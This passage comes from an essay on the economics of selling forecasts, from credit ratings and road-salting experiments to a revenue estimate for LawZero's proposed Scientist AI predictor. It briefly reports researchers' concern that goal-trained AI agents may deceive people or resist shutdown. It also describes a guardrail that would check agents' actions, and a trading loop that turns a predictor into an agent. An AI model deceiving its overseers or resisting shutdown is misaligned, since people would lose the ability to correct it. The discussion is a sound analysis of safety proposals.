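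Bond funds have analysts who could use a default probability, but a credit rating gives the funds' investors a limit they can check. Anyone can see whether a fund bought a bond rated below BBB-, while it would be hard to show that the fund had misused a probability. The limit could be a number, since catastrophe bond investors manage with an explicit expected loss, but contracts and regulations already refer to letter ratings.

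The four conditions usually occur together, because a firm that makes thousands of similar decisions can afford analysts. A few cases therefore can't show which condition matters most.

India's program of texting monsoon forecasts to farmers looks like an exception. A farmer plants once a season and has no analyst, yet the messages gave probabilities. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), who designed the program, explain in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that a forecaster can't see each farmer's circumstances. A 30% chance of a damaging dry spell after the first rains may be too risky for a family that lives off its crop, but acceptable to one with irrigation or an outside income. Any single recommendation would be wrong for one of them. But the farmers got the forecasts free, so the program doesn't show that they would pay for a probability.

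The probability also has to account for what the customer already knows. In one part of India, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after June 26. If it hasn't started by June 26, which any farmer can see, the chance is 42%. A farmer who relied on the 9% would be worse off than with no forecast. At longer lead times, AI weather models on their own did not reliably beat a simple calculation that adjusts the historical odds in this way, so Aitken and colleagues combined the two. They also used focus groups to find wording that farmers understood.

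### Experiments with salted roads

A road manager faces much the same decision as the grower in the frost example. In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006), 51 students played a game in which they decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost 1,000 tokens. Failing to salt before a freeze cost between 2,000 tokens on a Saturday and 10,000 on a Wednesday, so the cost-loss ratio ranged from 0.5 to 0.1.

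Every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some knew only that forecasts missed by about 2°F on average. Others saw the typical error for that night, and a final group saw both that error and the probability of freezing.

With a forecast of 34°F, the chance of freezing is about 16% if the forecast's typical error is 2°F and 31% if it is 4°F. On a Friday, when the penalty was 4,000 tokens, salting would be worthwhile only with the 4°F error.

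Students who saw only the temperature forecast made decisions that would earn an average of 14,180 tokens a game at the true odds. Also showing them the typical error of each night's forecast raised this to 15,590 and cut the variance of profit, a measure of risk, by 31%. Adding the probability of freezing raised it to 15,840, but that further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. People who know how uncertain a forecast is can apparently work out much of the probability information themselves.

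The students' actual earnings were nearly the same in all three groups (14,530 to 14,690 tokens a game) because luck hid the difference. In the last game, the students who saw the probability earned the least. A customer who judged the forecast by 90 nights of results would have seen little reason to pay for it.

Some customers would rather be told what to do. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers telling atmospheric scientists, "We need less data and more decision-level information." LeClerc, who worked with the psychologist Susan Joslyn, tested this idea with a version of the same game. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and failing to salt before a freeze cost $6,000, so students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Some students got advice from a computer that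 applied this rule perfectly.

These are the results for the 150 students who started with the more accurate forecasts:

| What students saw | Average extra cost per night, compared with the best choices | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and probability | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") | $205 | 2.8 |

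A student who followed the advice every night would have had no extra cost, but the group that got it did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the temperature. In another experiment, explaining the calculation or the long-run benefit didn't help either. One possible reason is that the advice often looked wrong. When the computer recommended salting at a 20% chance of freezing, the roads would not have frozen four times out of five.

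The students with probabilities did better than the others but still used them badly. Only 2 of the 155 who saw a probability or frequency described comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. Those who saw a probability and reported a cutoff salted at about 31% on average, instead of the optimal 17%. While the forecasts were accurate, their decisions had an expected cost of about $1,015 a night, slightly more than the $1,000 cost of salting every night.

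The prize money may have encouraged this. Students earned cash only if they finished with more than $24,000. Salting every night would have left them with exactly $24,000 and no prize, so it made sense to take risks.

Another 134 students saw the less accurate forecasts first, with errors twice as large, and the format made no significant difference for them, even after the forecasts improved. A vendor whose first forecasts are poor may therefore find it hard to win customers back by adding probabilities.

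In a third experiment, LeClerc gave students the advice and the probability together. Their expected cost was $1,034 a night, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only the temperature. No group saw the probability alone, so the experiment can't show how much the advice added.

### A game for wind-power traders

Students deciding whether to salt roads in an experiment may behave differently from energy traders. Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa (2021), in *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience*, describe a game based on a decision that traders face. Wind turbines shut down in winds of around 25 meters per second, and a trader who has already sold the power must then buy replacement power. Players chose between selling all of an offshore wind farm's expected output and selling half. The researchers introduced the game at an industry workshop and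 then released it to the public. It drew 105 players, some of whom may not have worked in energy.

In a game described by IEA Wind (2021), an international research program, players decided whether to sell only half their wind power in case the turbines shut down. Selling half saved twice as much in a shutdown as it cost when the turbines kept running, so it paid better if the chance of a shutdown was above 33%. Players decided once with a single forecast of wind and power, then again with percentiles from a 75-member ensemble. With the ensemble, 70% did at least as well as before.

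That figure overstates the ensemble's benefit, because it includes players who did no better with it. But the design may understate that benefit, because everyone saw the single forecast first and people often stick with a decision they have already made.

The ensemble also misled some players. In one situation the uncertainty looked small, so they expected no shutdown and wrongly sold everything. But a narrow forecast range just below the shutdown speed of 25 meters per second can be riskier than a wide range far below it.

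Many players asked for a single best guess to go with the range. Möhrlen and colleagues report that energy management systems at the time could not work with probabilistic forecasts, so the players' employers might not have been able to use the range. IEA Wind (2024) still listed skepticism, misinterpretation and reluctance as barriers to using probabilistic forecasts. Elia's purchases through Predico show that at least one operator has found a use for a range.

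### What people will pay for accuracy

Customers who use a probability well may still misjudge what it is worth. Suppose someone wins $100 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely events will happen. Without a forecast, they win half the time. A forecast that is right 60% of the time is worth $10, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth $40.

In a laboratory experiment, Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, found that the amount people would pay for information rose too slowly as it became more accurate, so they undervalued the most accurate information.

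They also too strongly preferred information that might make them certain. Suppose a shipment has a 50% chance of arriving on time, and a buyer can choose between two forecasts. One is a yes-or-no forecast that is right 75% of the time. The other predicts "late" for half of the late shipments and never for an on-time one. A "late" prediction, which comes a quarter of the time, is therefore certain to be right. Otherwise the chance of an on-time arrival is two-thirds. Both forecasts let the buyer guess correctly 75% of the time, so both are worth $25, but Ambuehl and Li's result suggests that people would tend to pay more for the second.

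Even people with experience in a field may undervalue information. Hoffman (2011) asked experts in internet business to guess the prices of real domain names and the quality of real websites, then let them buy information to improve their guesses. They paid too little for it, even when they knew how accurate it was.

These mistakes hurt a seller whose main advantage is a better probability. A forecaster who improves from 80% to 90% accuracy may gain less revenue than the improvement is worth, while a less accurate rival who sounds certain may charge too much. Ambuehl and Li attribute both mistakes mainly to how people revise their beliefs. A trading firm can avoid them by calculating what a forecast would have earned on past trades, which is one reason staff and software matter.

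### When the better forecast leads to worse decisions

Even a buyer who values accuracy correctly may choose the wrong forecast. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared ECMWF's conventional ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model, on European weather in 2021. They simulated users who always took the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast, then added up what those users would have paid.

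For frost protection 15 days ahead, the two models had similar temperature scores. But the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 15% for growers of hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, and raised them by up to 11% for growers of sensitive crops. For heat warnings 10 days ahead, it cut costs by up to 9% when the warning threshold was very high, though standard scores again differed little.

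A general score, like the Brier score in the orchard example, covers more than any one user needs. A grower whose crop dies at −4°C cares only about the odds near that temperature. Raeth and Ludwig simulated wind farms deciding how much power to promise, which depends on the whole range of wind speeds, and found that costs differed only slightly between models.

The largest differences come from particular combinations of crop and cost, and the study covers a single year. Each model was also judged against a different reconstruction of the weather, which could account for part of the gap. Still, the frost result is a warning for sellers that advertise their place on a public leaderboard, since a customer's costs could rise after switching to the top-ranked model.

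Finding the best model for a customer requires knowing that customer's costs. Raeth and Ludwig could not find any real weather-dependent decision with published costs, and they suggest such figures may often be commercially or politically sensitive. A seller that offers only a probability can instead supply an archive of its past forecasts, so that customers can privately test which model is best for their own costs. A small firm without an analyst probably wouldn't run that test and would have to rely on the general score.

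### Software between the forecast and the decision

Weather vendors such as Tomorrow.io already turn forecasts into alerts, and FICO earns a large part of its revenue from software that uses scores to make decisions. A company can sell decisions without its forecasting system acting on anything, because ordinary software can turn the forecasts into decisions, using the same rule as Raeth and Ludwig's simulated users.

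Take an ensemble of 50 simulations in which 40 show no ice on the roads, 8 show light ice and 2 show severe ice. Salting once costs $1,000 and salting all night costs $3,000. On an ordinary road without salt, light ice causes $5,000 of losses and severe ice $50,000. Salting once prevents all the losses from light ice and cuts the losses from severe ice to $20,000. Salting all night prevents both. On the road to a hospital, the losses from severe ice are ten times as high. The software averages the cost of each action over the 50 simulations:

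| Action | Ordinary road | Road to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $2,800 | $20,800 |
| Salt once | $1,800 | $9,000 |
| Salt all night | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The ordinary road is salted once and the hospital road all night, based on the same forecast. Each manager only has to enter the road's costs once. The same arrangement would have helped the students in LeClerc's study, almost none of whom worked out the right cutoff themselves.

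Producing the probabilities this software needs is becoming routine for forecasters. Mylne (2023) reports that Britain's Met Office planned to move to a forecasting system based entirely on ensembles. It is harder to find out each customer's costs and connect the software to the customer's existing systems. This work helps explain why FICO's margins are lower on software than on scores.

A seller that leaves others to turn its probabilities into decisions still pays for that work indirectly, because customers will pay less for the forecast. If a forecast would save a county $100,000 a year, but using it takes $70,000 a year of an analyst's time, the county will pay at most $30,000 for the forecast. If a software company could do the same work for $20,000, the county could pay up to $80,000. The forecaster would gain even if it wrote no software, though the software company would try to keep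 some of the $50,000 difference.

LeClerc's results suggest that the software should show the probability along with its recommendation. Students who got only a recommendation mostly ignored it, and they trusted the forecast less than those who got a frequency. Showing the probability would also let a road manager notice when the software has left something out, such as a marathon the next morning.

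Some customers want software to act on a probability without anyone reviewing each decision. A bank that checks millions of card payments can't have someone read a fraud probability for each, so it sets a threshold and lets software block any payment whose probability exceeds it. The predictor still supplies only the probability. The bank controls the system by choosing the threshold, and can raise it if too many honest customers complain.

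## What a general AI predictor could earn

FICO scores borrowers and Verisk models hurricanes, but neither can do the other's forecasting. A general AI predictor would forecast almost anything that can later be checked, from tomorrow's wind to the chance of an export ban. No company has reported what it earns from one, so an estimate has to start from what narrower forecasters earn.

### The Scientist AI proposal

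The best-known plan for such a system is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that AI agents trained to pursue goals will learn to deceive people or resist being shut down. Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

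Developers train ordinary language models to predict what a person would write next, then adjust them to give answers that people like. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Bengio described training on much the same text but labeling it differently. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the training data would record only that someone wrote this. The system would then search for the facts that best explain all the data, including why some people write false things, and give a probability that the Earth is flat.

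Developers would never reward the system for what happens after it answers, so its training would give it no reason to steer events. It would also have no memory of earlier questions. But a forecast could still change the outcome, as when a prediction that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This avoids self-fulfilling forecasts, but it makes the answer less useful to a client who plans to publish it.

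The 2025 proposal names three uses: helping scientists choose experiments, checking what AI agents are about to do, and helping researchers build more advanced AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds forecasting.

### LawZero's money and plans

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It had raised $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Gates Foundation gave it a grant that August, and LawZero (2025) mentioned drug discovery as a possible use. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), which will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computers in Canada (Riehl, 2026). LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure, though governments are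 now its largest known funders.

LawZero had not settled what it would sell when Patriquin (2026) visited for *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. It aims first to build a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. A bank's software treats suspicious card payments the same way. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* It might also build its methods into the models of companies such as Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, or eventually offer its own alternative to ChatGPT.

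Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, told Patriquin that the staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's. The C$300 million is therefore evidence of what governments will pay for safety research, but little evidence of what customers would pay for predictions.

Bengio doubts that predictions will make the most money. Companies build agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", he said at Davos in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). He now plans to go beyond a predictor, and in the 80,000 Hours interview he described turning it into an agent by asking it which actions would probably achieve a user's goal without causing harm.

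### What forecast producers earn

Here is one revenue figure for each of the eight cases, mostly from 2025 or 2026, with a rough estimate of how much of it customers pay for accuracy:

| Case | Annual revenue | What else customers pay for | Paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores (FICO) | $1,680 million | Mortgage rules that required the score | $600 million |
| Company ratings (Moody's and S&P) | $8,840 million | Rules and contracts that refer to ratings | $880 million |
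| Insurance models (Verisk and RMS) | $2,500 million | Insurers' pooled data, policy wording, software | $640 million |
| Public weather forecasts | $0 | Taxpayers fund them | $0 |
| Commercial weather vendors | $550 million | Advertising, alerts, measurements | $380 million |
| Grid operators' prizes | Under $1 million | Nothing else | Under $1 million |
| Prediction markets (Kalshi and Polymarket) | $5,800 million | Betting | $50 million |
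| Paid political and business forecasts | $50 million | Explanations and advice | $50 million |
| Total | $19,420 million | | $2,600 million |

The accuracy column depends on several judgments. It values FICO's mortgage scores at $0.99 each, the price TransUnion charges for VantageScore, and excludes revenue from people who pay to see their own scores. It counts a tenth of ratings revenue, because KMV, which sold explicit default probabilities, earned less than a tenth as much as Moody's ratings did. The insurance figure assumes that Verisk's catastrophe models earn about as much as RMS did in 2021.

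Moody's paid about six times annual revenue for RMS. At that ratio, the valuations of The Weather Company, DTN, Tomorrow.io and WindBorne imply combined annual revenue of $550 million, or $380 million without The Weather Company, which depends on advertising. For prediction markets, only hypothetical sales of Polymarket's data count as payment for accuracy. The $50 million for political and business forecasts is a guess.

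On these assumptions, customers pay about $2.6 billion a year for accuracy, or 13% of the total. Even that may be too high, because card issuers choose FICO partly out of habit and insurers need models that regulators accept. But the table leaves out smaller vendors and what companies spend on their own predictions, such as banks' default models and hedge funds' weather teams.

### Low, middle and high estimates

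The owner of a general predictor could win some of the existing customers, sell to organizations that buy no forecasts now, trade on the forecasts, and charge for checking AI agents. Adding these up gives:

revenue = share won × $2.6 billion + new customers × yearly fee + trading capital × 10% + share of AI risk products × size of that market

The last column below starts from the middle estimate of $1.57 billion and changes one assumption at a time to its low and high values:

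| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Total if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of existing spending on accuracy | 5% | 20% | 50% | $1.2 to $2.4 billion |
| New customers | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | $1.1 to $6.1 billion |
| Yearly fee per new customer | $1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $1.2 to $2.1 billion |
| Trading capital | $0 | $2 billion | $20 billion | $1.4 to $3.4 billion |
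| Market for AI risk products | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $21 billion | $1.6 to $3.3 billion |
| Predictor's share of that market | 1% | 10% | 25% | $1.3 to $2.1 billion |

Some of these numbers are based on the cases. The low figure of 10,000 new customers is how many customers ICE has for its financial data. The 10% trading return is about what Citadel's main fund earned in 2025, a poor year for it. The market size for AI risk products comes from a forecast by the research firm Precedence Research, which Patriquin cites. The forecast is for growth of nearly 500% to $21 billion by 2035, which implies about $3.5 billion now. Much of that spending is on security and compliance tools that make no predictions. The other assumptions are guesses, chosen to be far enough apart to show what matters.

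| Source of revenue | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | $130 million | $520 million | $1,300 million |
| New customers | $10 million | $500 million | $10,000 million |
| Trading | $0 | $200 million | $2,000 million |
| Checking AI agents | $35 million | $350 million | $5,250 million |
| Total | $175 million | $1,570 million | $18,550 million |

The research group Epoch AI puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion a year, and the writer Benjamin Todd gave the same figure in October 2026. The middle estimate of what the predictor could earn is 1.6% of that, the low estimate 0.2% and the high estimate 19%. Even if the predictor took every dollar in the table of eight cases, including the ratings fees and betting commissions, it would earn about a fifth as much as those two companies.

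It could still be a good business. Moody's paid six times revenue for RMS, and at that multiple a company with $1.57 billion in revenue would be worth about $10 billion. Cohere's valuation is $6.8 billion, and OpenAI's was $852 billion in March.

The total depends most on the number of new customers. Raising that number from 100,000 to a million, with every other assumption at its middle value, almost quadruples the total. It is also the assumption with the least evidence, because none of the eight industries has sold cheap forecasts on every subject to ordinary businesses.

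### Why it could earn more

A specialist needs enough customers on one subject to cover its costs. Suppose it costs $500,000 a year to forecast the supply of an obscure metal, and 20 manufacturers would each gain $10,000 from the forecasts. Their total gain would be only $200,000, so no specialist would enter the market. A general predictor already exists, and answering questions about one more metal costs it very little. If there were 10,000 such subjects with 20 buyers each, and each buyer paid $2,500, the predictor would earn $500 million, which matches the middle estimate for new customers.

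Lower prices could also lead clients to buy forecasts far more often. At $5 a question, a client that would pay human forecasters $2.5 million for one round of 500 questions could have all of them updated daily for $912,500 a year. Three such clients would bring in more than $2.5 million a year, even at a thousandth of the price per question. This is an optimistic case, because few clients need daily updates on everything.

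Customers might also be required to buy a predictor. Mortgage lenders paid FICO about ten times VantageScore's price when the rules gave them no alternative. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. If insurers began to require an independent check before covering a company's AI agents, the seller of an approved guardrail could charge much more than its accuracy alone would justify. The companies being checked would probably pay for the checks, and the same arrangement led rating agencies to give generous grades.

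### Why it could earn less

The companies that sell agents also sell predictions, since ChatGPT and Claude will give a probability on request. Scott Alexander estimates that they are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. A business that already pays for one of them would need a reason to buy a second subscription. If competition pushed the yearly fee for new customers from $5,000 to $50, the middle estimate would fall to about $1.1 billion, and existing customers would probably demand lower prices too.

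Bengio would presumably answer that his predictor is more honest because nobody has trained it to please its users. This could be an advantage, but customers can't see it in a single answer, and they would need new evidence of it for each new version of the model.

The predictor also has to be accurate enough to compete. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, some critics of Scientist AI argue that it may arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. These critics are mainly concerned with safety, but the argument also applies to sales, since a trader has no use for an honest forecast that is less accurate than the market price.

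Some of the safety features would reduce sales. The 2025 proposal would withhold a prediction that might influence an election, and Good Judgment's clients pay for political forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would withhold any answer whose release seemed too likely to cause harm. A client who pays for forecasts of wars and bank failures might be refused the answers it values most.

More than a fifth of the middle estimate is revenue from checking agents, which exists only if other companies keep selling agents. If predictors replace agents, the middle estimate falls to $1.2 billion.

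### When the owner trades on the forecasts

Trading requires no customers, but the 10% return may be too optimistic, because no forecaster on ForecastBench had clearly beaten market prices by August 2026. Rivals with similar models would also shrink the gains, as happened to the funds that shared a weather forecast.

A general predictor could look for mistakes in many small markets at once, where it may have fewer rivals. But each market can absorb only a little money. A trader who could put $1 million into each of 1,000 of them and earn 10% would make $100 million, half the middle estimate for trading.

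An owner who trades on the forecasts is also using the predictor to act on the world, even though the predictor only answers questions. Suppose a program asks it for the chance that gas prices will rise, calculates how much to stake and places the order. The order moves the price, and the program includes the new price in its next question. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of loop, in which the next question includes the system's answers and the latest observations, as the way to turn Scientist AI into an agent.

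The 2026 safety argument covers only the predictor. It doesn't rule out using the predictor inside an agent, and it excludes harm by people who deliberately misuse the predictor. A trading program with a spending limit is much less dangerous than an agent that can do anything on the internet. The owner could also have a person approve each trade, but that would slow the program down in markets where traders already compete to be the first to read a new weather forecast.

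The owner of an honest predictor could still mislead subscribers. For example, an owner that had bet on higher gas prices could publish only the forecasts of a cold winter. Subscribers who suspected this might cancel, so adding trading revenue to sales revenue could overstate the total. In the middle estimate, trading earns $200 million and forecast sales bring in $1.02 billion. If trading drove away a fifth of those sales, the owner would gain nothing from it.
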